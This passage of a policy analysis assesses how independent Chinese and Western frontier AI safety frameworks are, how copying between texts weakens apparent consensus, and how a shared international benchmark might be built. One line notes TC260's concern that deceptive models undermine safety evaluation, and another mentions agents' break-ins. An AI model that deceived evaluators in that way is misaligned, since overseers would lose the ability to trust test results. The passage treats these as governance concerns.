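Suppose Company X had chosen the 60% limit in the invented clause on virology questions after seeing its own model score 55%. The clause would still earn 12 points for specificity, but an assessor would have good reason to distrust the number. So an assessor also needs to know who wrote a clause, what they stood to gain from its wording, and whether they worked it out themselves.

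### Four questions

People tend to call a source independent or not, as if there were only one thing to be independent of. It is better to ask four questions:

- Is the author independent of the developers the text will judge?
- Is the author independent of the government?
- Is the author independent of whoever pays for the work?
- Did the author reach the text without copying another one?

Organizations that are independent of developers and governments often draw on those groups' documents. METR, for instance, is neither a developer nor a government body, but it based its example framework (METR, 2025) primarily on the EU Code of Practice and secondarily on its own comparison of company policies. If the Code and the example framework both recommend a measure, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the Code itself.

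| Text | Independent of developers? | Independent of government? | Independent of funders? | Reached without copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Partly: companies helped to draft it | No: CAC guided the work | Not separate from government | Unclear: it builds on versions 1.0 and 2.0 |
| AIIA commitments | No: they are the companies' own promises | No: CAICT, a state-affiliated academy, runs AIIA's secretariat | Unclear | No: some wording matches the Seoul commitments |
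| Shanghai framework | Partly: the laboratory also builds models | No: one of its two authors is a state-backed laboratory | No for the laboratory; unclear for Concordia AI | Partly: related work cites Western developers |
| Open-weight companion | No: Z.AI co-wrote it | Partly: no government co-author, but it adopts the Shanghai framework's lines | No for Z.AI; unclear for Concordia AI | No: it adapts the Shanghai framework and many Western sources |
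| EU Code of Practice | Partly: developers commented on the drafts | No: it serves an EU law | Not separate from government | Partly: lawmakers have used company frameworks as a reference |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No: its own staff wrote it | Yes, apart from the laws it must satisfy | No: the company pays its authors | Unclear: it shares many elements with other companies' policies |
| METR's example framework | Partly: it draws on company policies | Partly: it draws on an EU code | Unclear | No: METR names its sources |

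None of the seven texts gets a clear "yes" on all four questions. Google DeepMind's framework does no better on the first question than the AIIA commitments or the open-weight companion. When Flynn and colleagues announced a new version of that framework, they were describing limits that their own employer had written for itself. An assessor who rejected every text that got a "no" would have nothing left to cite, so the answers are more useful for deciding which clauses need support from another source.

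### Companies and officials at TC260

Companies helped TC260 draft version 3.0, as Xinhua reported, and had also helped with version 2.0. Lin (2025) writes in an official newspaper article, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, that the Chinese government drafted version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and "leading enterprises".

TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026 lists 22 drafting organisations, including CAC's data and technology centre, two state-owned banks and bodies under the ministries for health, education and emergency management. Six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Huawei, Kuaishou, Volcano Engine and Xiaomi. Four of these (Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Huawei and Volcano Engine) also belong to groups that signed the AIIA commitments, so the guide and the commitments come partly from the same organisations.

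This list does not show who drafted the framework. TC260's version 3.0 ends with acknowledgements, and an assessor who wants to hold Huawei or Alibaba to a clause should first check whether the company appears there. Company drafters know what is feasible, which makes a text more practical, but they also have an interest in clauses that describe what they already do.

TC260 sometimes openly bases its guidance on existing industry practice. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes a May 2026 guideline in which the committee distils "mainstream industry practices" into a general reference. A small company can learn a lot from such a guideline. But a large developer that cites it to defend its safeguards may be citing a description of its own behaviour, which shows that the behaviour is common but not that it is good enough.

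Companies can also influence formal standards through industry groups. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that such groups could bring AI users and security vendors together to write group standards, and then industry and even national standards. Once a clause is in a national standard, readers may no longer be able to tell that a vendor proposed it.

### CAICT as partner and judge

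The AIIA commitments are clearly not independent, because the companies that made them are the ones an assessor would use them to judge. CAICT's dependence is less obvious. It is a research academy under the industry ministry and has no model of its own to defend, so it could in principle check what companies do.

CAICT has become a partner of the companies it reports on. In November 2026 it launched a self-discipline pact on AI agents with Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba, Douyin and others, 20 organisations in all, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). The pact's eight measures include some on safety, such as risk assessment, monitoring while an agent runs, and automatic cut-offs when it behaves abnormally. If CAICT later reported that companies were keeping the pact, it would be reporting on the success of an initiative it had co-founded. The same problem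 affects its summaries of how companies carried out the 2024 commitments.

### A laboratory, a social enterprise and a developer

Shanghai AI Laboratory relies on state backing and competes, at least in research, with the developers whose models it tests. In their 2025 risk report, Chen and colleagues tested 18 models: eight Chinese, nine American and one French. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from the laboratory itself.

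The laboratory avoided judging its own models by leaving them out, but the report therefore contains no evidence of how it would treat a model it wanted to release. The results show no obvious national favouritism in the choice of models, since the laboratory used the same zones for Chinese and American ones. A stronger check would be for another institute to apply the same limits to the laboratory's own models and compare the zones.

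Concordia AI, the framework's other author, calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" in the open-weight framework. Tse and colleagues do not say there who funds it. A social enterprise may be funded by grants, fees or both. A grant-maker might care which risks the group emphasises, and a paying client might care how strictly it grades. An assessor should ask Concordia AI who its main funders are and whether any developers pay it before treating "independent" as an answer to the third question.

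Concordia AI also has several roles. It writes frameworks with developers and laboratories, tracks models' risks on its own monitoring platform, and comments on Chinese policy for foreign readers. None of this shows bias, but if the same view appears in a framework, a platform rating and a newsletter from Concordia AI, an assessor should count it as one opinion.

The dependence is clearest in the open-weight framework, where three of the eight named contributors work for Z.AI. The company publishes the weights of its leading models, and the framework sets rules for doing so. The framework also presents Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of how to handle dual-use risks. Z.AI employees would find it easier than outside authors to judge that release favorably.

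The conflict affects some clauses less than others. Tse and colleagues say that misuse thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, and that outside auditors need full access to the weights. Both rules would make Z.AI's releases slower and more expensive. A developer is more believable when it argues for a burden on itself, so Z.AI's authorship does little to reduce the credibility of these clauses.

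Other passages suit Z.AI's interests. Tse and colleagues suggest that the open community's help in finding threats may allow capability thresholds to rise over time. They also leave out loss of control. Either position could be correct, but an assessor should want confirmation from someone who does not publish open weights before relying on it.

### What copying does to agreement

Assessors often point out that several texts recommend the same measure. How strongly this agreement supports the measure depends on the answer to the fourth question. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often drafters include good and bad measures.

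Suppose a text includes a given measure with probability 0.8 if the measure is good practice and 0.4 if it is not. Finding the measure in one text then multiplies the odds that it is good practice by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.

If two texts are independent, the probability that both include a measure is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the measure is good practice and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.16 = 4.

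Now suppose there is a 0.75 probability that the drafters of the second text simply copied the first, and a 0.25 probability that they decided for themselves. The first text includes the measure. The second then includes it with these probabilities:

- If the measure is good practice: 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.95.
- If it is not: 0.75 + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.85.

The second text contributes a ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Multiplying this by the first text's ratio of 2 gives about 2.2. The table shows the results for other probabilities of copying. Its last column is for an assessor who began at 50%, with no view either way.

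| Probability that the second text copied | Likelihood ratio from both texts | Probability that the measure is good practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 67% |

One text alone would have brought the assessor's estimate to 67%. At a copying probability of 0.75, the second text adds about two percentage points. It would take seven texts with the same chance of having copied the first to add as much as one independent text. A long list of frameworks that all recommend red-teaming may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

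If the second text leaves out a measure that the first includes, however, its drafters must have chosen to depart from the first text, so the omission counts in full as evidence. In the example, an omission has probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if the measure is good practice and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 if it is not. The ratio is one third, the same as for a fully independent text.

The companies' commitments fit this pattern. AIIA appears to have taken language on red-teaming and transparency from the Seoul commitments but left out the thresholds and the promise to stop. On these figures, its red-teaming clause adds little support for red-teaming, while its omission of thresholds counts fully as evidence against them. But the calculation assumes that drafters leave things out because they doubt their value. If the reason was economic policy, as Singer suggested, the omission reflects politics, and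 an assessor should not treat it as evidence that thresholds do not work.

A laboratory that borrows another's idea still produces new evidence if it tests the idea in its own experiment.

### Tracing who borrowed from whom

Citations are the best place to look for borrowing, and the Chinese frontier texts have many. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they introduce the idea of "frontier" risks. They also used Inspect, a testing tool that the UK AI Security Institute built. They ran their own tests, so their results are new evidence about the models. But if Inspect had a fault that made agents look weaker than they are, their laboratory and the institute could make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

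Tse and colleagues borrow more in the open-weight framework, citing about 80 works, including research or guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of Western developers. Their advice to filter hazardous training data rests partly on studies by British, American and Anthropic researchers. If Anthropic and Concordia AI both recommend filtering, an assessor should count the experiments behind the recommendation rather than the organisations repeating it.

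Even experimental evidence can be counted twice. The bibliography lists an OpenAI study of the worst-case risks of open-weight models once as a paper and once as a web page. Stephen Casper, whom Tse and colleagues thank for his feedback, is an author of at least six of the works they cite. His comments may well have improved the framework, but his approval of it would not be a separate reason to trust the findings of those works.

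Borrowing within China is harder to follow. Tse and colleagues attribute a passage on the duties of open-source communities to version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, but the matching reference is to version 3.0, so a reader cannot tell which version they used. CAICT, by contrast, says in the preface to its January 2026 report that the report builds on four of its earlier ones, so agreement among the five shows that CAICT has been consistent.

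Western texts also draw on one another. Company policies came first, and METR compared them while lawmakers used them as a reference. METR then built its example framework from the EU Code and its own comparison of the policies. METR (2025) later marked which passages in the example came from the Code, which from California's SB 53 and which from neither. A developer that copies the example should keep these markings so that an assessor can see where each clause came from. None of the Chinese texts has similar markings.

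There is far less evidence of Western drafters borrowing from China. The sources METR names are the EU Code, a Californian law and the policies of companies outside mainland China. Drafters can read a text without citing it, so Chinese documents may still have had some influence. But an assessor who finds the same measure in both the EU Code and the Shanghai framework has more reason to suspect copying from west to east than the reverse.

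Two documents may also share ideas because their drafters attended the same meetings, even if they never read each other's work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese experts took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and in a global statement on extinction risk from AI. Those events helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. But a small group of Chinese scientists had raised concerns in the late 2010s, before either event, so it would be wrong to assume that all Chinese interest in the subject came from abroad.

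Of the Chinese sources, the TC260 framework is probably the most independent of Western texts, because it began from different concerns and covers many subjects they omit. When it includes the same measure as they do, such as human approval for an agent's high-risk operations, that agreement deserves more weight than agreement from another company policy would. Its independence is likely rather than certain, since TC260 also draws on industry reports for its cases.

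### Who checks that developers comply

Independence matters again once a text is in force, because someone has to check whether developers follow it. In China, much of the testing capacity sits in institutions close to the state. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represents the country internationally and does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues found that three of its members do: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether a model harms China's national image to whether it could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, and the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. An assessor who hears that a model "passed" a state-backed evaluation should therefore ask what the evaluators tested.

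An OhmyNews opinion piece claims that CAC refers to the TC260 framework's risk categories in security assessments and when deciding whether a developer can register a public chatbot, and that it looks harder at agents that can call tools. That would give a non-binding text considerable force. But the article cites no official source. It also presents the appendix on trustworthy AI as new in version 3.0, although Sheehan and Singer had already described it in version 2.0. An assessor should check the claim with CAC or with a developer that has been through the process.

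Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that the science of measuring these risks was immature everywhere. Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can be wrong if its tests are poor.

Outsiders see little of what Chinese authorities learn. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.AI removed its public ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and said that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. There may be good security reasons for this, since attackers can use a published flaw until someone fixes it, but assessors abroad still have to rely on what the state chooses to release.

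Western checking is more open but has less force. The UK and American institutes test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and publish some of the results. Both are government bodies, so they are no more independent of the state than CAICT, but they are more independent of the developers because they do not write the developers' commitments. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure of incidents either. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their agents' break-ins largely by choice and could stop doing so.

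In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, ANI reported. Six American technology companies also signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, though the Associated Press described the accord as self-policing. An embedded evaluator can see unreleased models and internal logs that an outside tester would not, but also has a closer relationship with the company. Before relying on an evaluator's report, an assessor should find out who pays the evaluator, who can end the arrangement, and whether the evaluator may publish a finding the company dislikes.

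For a reader outside both systems, a British institute's published test of a Chinese model is usually better evidence than an unpublished Chinese approval of the same model, because the reader can examine the test's method. A Chinese regulator with access to the developer's files might reasonably rank the approval higher.

### Whether state involvement disqualifies a text

Some readers will want to set the TC260 framework aside because a government regulator, CAC, guided it. They have better reasons for this than suspicion of foreign governments. CAC's main concern in AI has been political content, and Chinese policy openly ties standards to economic growth. A government guide to AI industry standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has the stated goal of "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry". Sheehan and Singer concluded that China was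 giving more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric, and a government with that priority may not write demanding rules for its developers.

Regulators everywhere write standards. The British regulator HSE gives most weight to its own Approved Codes of Practice, the EU Code supports an EU law, and NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. Excluding every government-backed text would remove the sources that courts and inspectors trust most, and leave frameworks written by companies with a direct financial interest in the result. State authorship can also give a text authority, because companies have to listen to a regulator.

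This reply defeats a blanket exclusion of state authors, but it does not show that they all deserve equal trust. HSE's codes have to hold up in courts that can rule against the government. CAC both guides the text and supervises the companies, and an outsider has less chance of winning an argument about what the text should say. TC260 publishes some drafts for comment, as it did with the January practice guide, but consultation is a weaker check than a court.

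An assessor should ask what the state would gain from each clause. An entry blaming foreign export controls for supply risks serves China's position in a trade dispute, so it deserves almost no weight as evidence about safety. Clauses on ideological content serve political control. A requirement that agents have minimal permissions has no obvious diplomatic or political benefit, and it slows product development in an industry the state wants to grow. That clause is more credible because, if anything, it goes against the state's interest.

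Western developers deserve the same scrutiny. An OhmyNews opinion piece argues that leading American companies can gain from strict safety standards because these raise costs for rivals trying to catch up. A demanding clause therefore does not always hurt the company that wrote it. For example, a requirement for 500 expert attacks before release might cost OpenAI a small part of its budget but keep a new competitor out of the market. An assessor should check whether a cheaper measure would give the same protection before accepting the expensive one as a standard for everybody.

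## How a shared international benchmark could include the Chinese documents

A developer that sells the same model in Shanghai, Brussels and California faces several safety texts, and nobody has settled how they fit together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that separate efforts may duplicate work and leave people unsure which rules apply where. It lists the Shanghai framework among independent proposals, and the Chinese government's work among regional efforts, alongside that of the EU and NIST. At least one author is affiliated with Concordia AI, so the paper's mention of the Shanghai framework is not an outside endorsement.

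A shared benchmark would let assessors in different countries judge developers by the same standard. There are at least three ways to build one.

### Common core, table of equivalents or joint list

To find a common core, drafters compare the existing texts and keep only the practices that appear in all of them. No government has to accept a foreign rule, because its own side's text already includes every practice in the core. For the same reason, a developer that skips a core practice can't claim that its own side's text leaves that practice out. The drawback is that a practice is dropped if even one text omits it. Adding a text can therefore shorten the list but never lengthen it, and the core can't include more than the weakest text does.

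A shared benchmark could use a table that matches clauses in Chinese texts to equivalent clauses in Western ones, without changing any of the texts. If a Chinese developer shows that it has met a Chinese clause, an assessor abroad treats it as having met the matching Western one. NIST already publishes such tables, called crosswalks, between its AI Risk Management Framework and other documents. Tables like these save paperwork and are easier to accept politically, but someone has to decide which clauses match.

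Some matches hold in only one direction. A developer that has tested a model for the four risks in the EU Code before release has probably also met the testing promise in the Chinese industry commitments, but one that has met the Chinese promise may have tested only whether its model gives sound medical advice. The table would have to record each match's direction, and someone would have to review it every year because TC260 has replaced its framework every September.

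A joint list takes the strongest version of each practice from any document. It might take incident reports from the EU Code, suspension in the red zone from the Shanghai framework, and cancellation of a retired agent's passwords from the TC260 framework. This gives the most protection and makes good use of the Chinese texts. However, nobody has agreed to such a list as a whole, and perhaps no developer meets it. The list would describe the state of the art, so an assessor could not fault a careful developer merely for falling short of it.

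The strongest requirement can also be hard to identify. One text may require tests before every update without specifying what to test for, while another specifies the risks but requires full tests less often. A list that required every test at every update would impose a burden that neither group of drafters had considered.

### Eight practices in five texts

The common core is the easiest of the three to try out. The table below covers the TC260 framework, the industry commitments in their July 2025 wording, the Shanghai framework, the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU Code. (Seoul is only loosely "Western", since South Korea co-hosted the summit and Zhipu signed.)

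"Requires" means a developer following the text must carry out the practice, even if the text is voluntary. "Mentions" means the text covers the subject without requiring the practice, or requires only part of it. A question mark means published accounts of the text don't settle whether it includes the practice, so an assessor would have to find the clause. The Shanghai column follows the structure of version 1.0, and anyone using it should confirm each mark in version 2.0.

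| Practice | TC260 | Industry commitments | Shanghai | Seoul | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Mentions | Mentions | Requires | Mentions | Requires |
| Capability thresholds | Omits | Mentions | Requires | Requires | Requires |
| Testing before release | Mentions | Requires | Requires | Requires | Requires |
| Outside evaluation | ? | Omits | ? | Mentions | Requires |
| Protection of weights | Mentions | Omits | ? | Requires | Requires |
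| Incident reporting | ? | Omits | ? | Mentions | Requires |
| Monitoring after release | Mentions | Mentions | Requires | Mentions | Requires |
| Stop condition | Omits | Omits | Requires | Requires | Requires |

The TC260 column is the most open to dispute. TC260 discusses how deceptive models undermine safety evaluation, which is enough for a "mentions" on testing. If its guidelines for model development (5.1) call for testing before release, the mark should be "requires". TC260 has five risk grades but no known capability level that moves a model from one grade to the next, so it gets an "omits" for thresholds. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 stop a running system but don't prohibit its release.

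In the industry commitments, the promise to assess abuse in "frontier fields" is part of threat modelling, and the "realistic" baselines are loose thresholds. Signatories promise a procedure for responding to incidents but do not promise to report them to anyone. They also promise to monitor hardware and software, but this monitoring might reveal little about how a model behaves.

The Seoul signatories encourage outsiders to report flaws and promise to work towards sharing information, but these commitments don't require them to report incidents. The EU Code covers all eight practices, though it allows exceptions to outside evaluation, such as for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed.

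### How thin the core is

None of the eight practices is required by all five texts. Testing before release comes closest, since four texts require it. All five texts at least mention three of the practices: threat modelling, testing before release and monitoring after release. The question marks cannot change either count, because the industry commitments omit all three practices that have one.

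A developer could meet this core by thinking about who might misuse its model, running some tests and watching what happens after launch. Most software companies could say they already do this. The core does not specify which test results are unacceptable, whether anyone outside the company must see them, or when the company must stop.

Even the three that remain may mean different things in different texts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are. They compare two proposals. One estimates risk along scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the chance of each step depends on the steps before it.

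The choice of method can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time overall. If a developer treats the steps as independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But attackers who manage one step are often skilled enough to manage the next. If each later step succeeds 90% of the time after a success and 10% after a failure, each still succeeds half the time overall, but the whole attack succeeds about 36% of the time (0.5 × 0.9³). Two developers could both say they had modelled the threat and report risks that differ by a factor of about six.

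The core depends more on which Chinese texts are included than on anything else in the table. Without the TC260 framework, the core has one firm practice, testing before release, which the other four texts all require. Without the industry commitments as well, it has three, because the remaining three texts all require capability thresholds and a stop condition too. Protection of weights would be a fourth if the Shanghai framework requires it.

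That smaller group gives an assessor a procedure to use in a release decision: set a limit, test the model against it, and stop if the model exceeds it. But the Shanghai framework has no legal force, and no company is known to have adopted it. Chinese regulators and developers could fairly say they never agreed to its stop condition. Drafters therefore have to choose between a core with more official backing in China and one that gives assessors more to use.

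Adding more Western and international texts would also shrink the core. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. Only some of the companies provided for reporting serious incidents, and the companies differed in when and how far they involved outsiders. The general standards ISO 31000 on risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting, and such standards rarely include third-party testing.

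The choice of rows also favours the Western side, because all eight practices are familiar from Western debates about frontier models. If the rows were agent identity, least privilege, human approval and cancelling an agent's access when it is retired, the TC260 framework would do well and the Seoul commitments would include none of them. NIST's tenets for agent identity would match at least the first three. A fair drafting group would let each side nominate practices before counting began, which might produce a useful second core of practices for agents.

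### Where it could be agreed

Several bodies could contribute to a shared benchmark, but few of them write rules for developers.

| Place | What it can produce | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committees | International standards agreed by national standards bodies | Votes through its national body |
| Singapore Consensus | Shared priorities for safety research | Chinese researchers took part in the first edition, in 2025 |
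| UN scientific panel | Reports on the evidence | Chinese experts are among its 40 members |
| International AI Safety Report | A synthesis of research on risks and safeguards | Nominated an expert to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition |
| Network of government AI safety institutes | Common test methods and joint tests | Not a founding member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Depends on its mandate | Proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as the intended seat |
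| US–China AI dialogue | Understandings between the two governments | One of the two parties |

The ISO/IEC route is the most promising way to produce a text that regulators can cite, because each country's standards body can help write the standard and then adopt it. The existing AI standards are not enough because, as *Open Problems* notes, ISO/IEC 23894 and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, mainly address narrow AI systems. ISO also reviews its standards every five years, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, whereas TC260 revises its framework annually. A standard would stay useful longer if it set the procedure and left test scores to an annex that experts could update more often.

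Ziosi and colleagues want a future standard to set out in advance the decisions a risk evaluation can lead to, such as proceeding, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding a release. The Shanghai framework's zones already do roughly this, so drafters could use them as a worked example. The framework is unclear about whether a red rating stops development or only deployment, and drafters would have to settle that. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend linking every threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm, which would help with a weakness that the Chinese and Western texts share.

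Drafters would also have to agree on a definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities, while Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The difference matters for a framework like TC260's, whose first stated priority is promoting innovation, because the ISO 31000 definition would let a developer count slower growth as a risk and weigh it against the danger of a release. *Open Problems* gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, which seems right for a benchmark about catastrophic harm.

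TC260 is China's counterpart to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, but a different Chinese committee is the counterpart to SC 42, the subcommittee on AI. TC260's work would not automatically reach SC 42, so someone in China would have to propose it there.

The Singapore Consensus, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report focus mainly on evidence. The first edition of the Singapore Consensus listed research problems in building, assessing and controlling AI. An assessor would need to find a clause addressed to developers in the 2026 edition before citing it as a benchmark. The UN General Assembly asked its panel for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and that mandate covers the preliminary report of July 2026. The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies either. All three could still settle factual disputes that hold up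 a standard, such as how well filtering training data protects a model against later tampering.

The network of safety institutes, which began in November 2024 without China, is better placed to develop common tests because its members test models. Members of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to these institutes, also test models, so the two groups could hold a joint exercise without China joining the network.

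China would have great influence in its proposed cooperation organisation, but the United States looks unlikely to take part. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred term for AI.) Without the United States, the organisation's benchmark would leave out the home country of most of the leading closed models.

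### Whether the November exchange took place

The US–China dialogue is the only one of these venues limited to the two governments with the most advanced developers. They held the first session in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November.

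Some of the planned agenda for the US-China AI talks was closely related to a benchmark. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On the Chinese side, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, set out three possible subjects. The first was a common way to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The third was bringing more countries into the discussion.

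Four of the five texts also require testing before release. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, similarly proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Since most of the texts already share this principle, diplomats could begin with the details that the texts leave open, such as which risks the tests must cover and whether an altered copy of an open-weight model needs its own test.

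The two sides set the second session for 27 November, with preparations running through the trade-talks mechanism, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There appears to be no public confirmation that the session took place or that either side cancelled it. An assessor should treat the question as open and not cite any agreement from the session unless one of the governments publishes it.

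The session is separate from the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, though some coverage made the two easy to confuse. For example, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a new "Shenzhen dialogue" that would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. But on 24 November, after the leaders had met, the caption to Abiri's article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

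The Shenzhen meeting did not produce a safety benchmark either. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. In an interview reported by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not set a standard for when a company's model is safe to release.

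### Trade and political content

The drafters can easily keep the Chinese politics that Western readers may object to, such as TC260's complaint about export controls, out of the benchmark's text. They can choose practices from the Chinese documents one by one and leave out every clause that does not reduce a danger from the model. None of the eight practices in the table depends on a position on trade or ideology.

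Keeping trade out of the negotiations is harder. The AI dialogue runs through the same channel as the tariff talks, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on chips. The United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. By 4 December, Beijing was warning of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

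According to the same report, China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking. Such a rule could serve a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. Officials would have to decide how capable a tool must be before it is controlled. If China publishes its criteria, drafters could compare them with the cyber thresholds in Western company frameworks.

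Technical experts can make progress while trade talks are stuck, because ISO committees and joint research projects can work without a summit. The governments can still refuse to adopt what the experts write.

### Secret tests

Developers and governments have good reasons to keep tests for dangerous capabilities secret. A published set of virology questions could help someone plan an attack, and a developer could train its model on the answers. A test of cyber skills might reveal which software flaws a government knows about. But an assessor can't accept a foreign test as equivalent without knowing what it measures.

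The two sides could share a test's design without sharing its contents. They could disclose the number of tasks, the tools the model had, how long it ran and what counted as success. Before the test, a tester could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed them.

Open-weight models would also let institutes compare results. Suppose a British and a Chinese institute each run their own secret test on the same ten models, chosen because their abilities are close to the limit, and publish only which models exceeded it. If each institute had flagged models by tossing a coin, they would agree on at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time. Agreement on nine would therefore be good evidence that the tests measure something similar, though both could share a blind spot.

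This would work well with models such as GLM-5.3, which both institutes could run on their own machines, but not with a closed model if its developer refused one of them access. The two tests might also give similar results on today's models and different results on a stronger one, so the institutes would have to repeat the exercise.

### Checking a rival's compliance

Rivals may sign up to a benchmark and then ignore it. The announcement of an understanding on military AI settled little. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel has a similar gap. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times preview of the talks, asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be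 at each end of the line.

A treaty that limited what each country may build would need strong verification, but a shared benchmark needs less of it. An assessor judges one developer at a time and can ask it for evidence. If the developer refuses, the assessor can decline to credit the safeguard, whatever the Chinese or US government says about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same Straits Times article, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

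Outsiders can test a published open-weight model or the safeguards on a public service, but they cannot easily confirm that a laboratory protects its weights, reports every incident or stops training after a bad result. To cover those practices, a shared benchmark would need inspectors whom both sides accept, or each side would have to rely on the other's regulator. Neither arrangement looks likely soon, so the first version should probably concentrate on practices that outsiders can test.

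### A floor that developers treat as a ceiling

With a core this thin, a developer could adopt the three remaining practices, advertise that it follows an "international benchmark", and resist any further demand. A regulator that had previously expected outside evaluation or a stop condition would then find it harder to insist on them.

Drafters could reduce this danger by stating in the text that meeting the common core does not show that a frontier model is safe. The core would be only a minimum, as good practice already is for some major hazards in Britain. Drafters could also set two levels, with the core as the first and a second that adds thresholds, protection of weights and a stop condition. Developers would state which level they had met, so a company that had met only the first could not easily appear to have met the second.

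Levels have a weakness too, because companies may stay on the lowest one indefinitely. A deadline for moving up would help, but the governments would have to agree on it, and they have not yet agreed even on the first level. A table of equivalents looks like the better place to start, because it would show where the industry commitments fall short of the EU Code without lowering the Code to match them.

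### Whether a Western regulator could cite a Chinese text

A regulator can consult any document, but it needs a legal basis to hold a company to one. The British list of sources for good practice is open-ended, so HSE could in principle recognise a foreign text after assessing it. The obstacle would be persuading HSE, or whichever body becomes responsible for frontier AI, that the text describes what a careful developer should do.

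Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Only recognised European standards bodies can adopt a harmonised standard, so a TC260 document could not qualify directly. Its content could still become part of one if an ISO/IEC committee adopted it and the European bodies then adopted the resulting international standard. The Act also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice, so drafters of a revised Code could consider the Shanghai framework.

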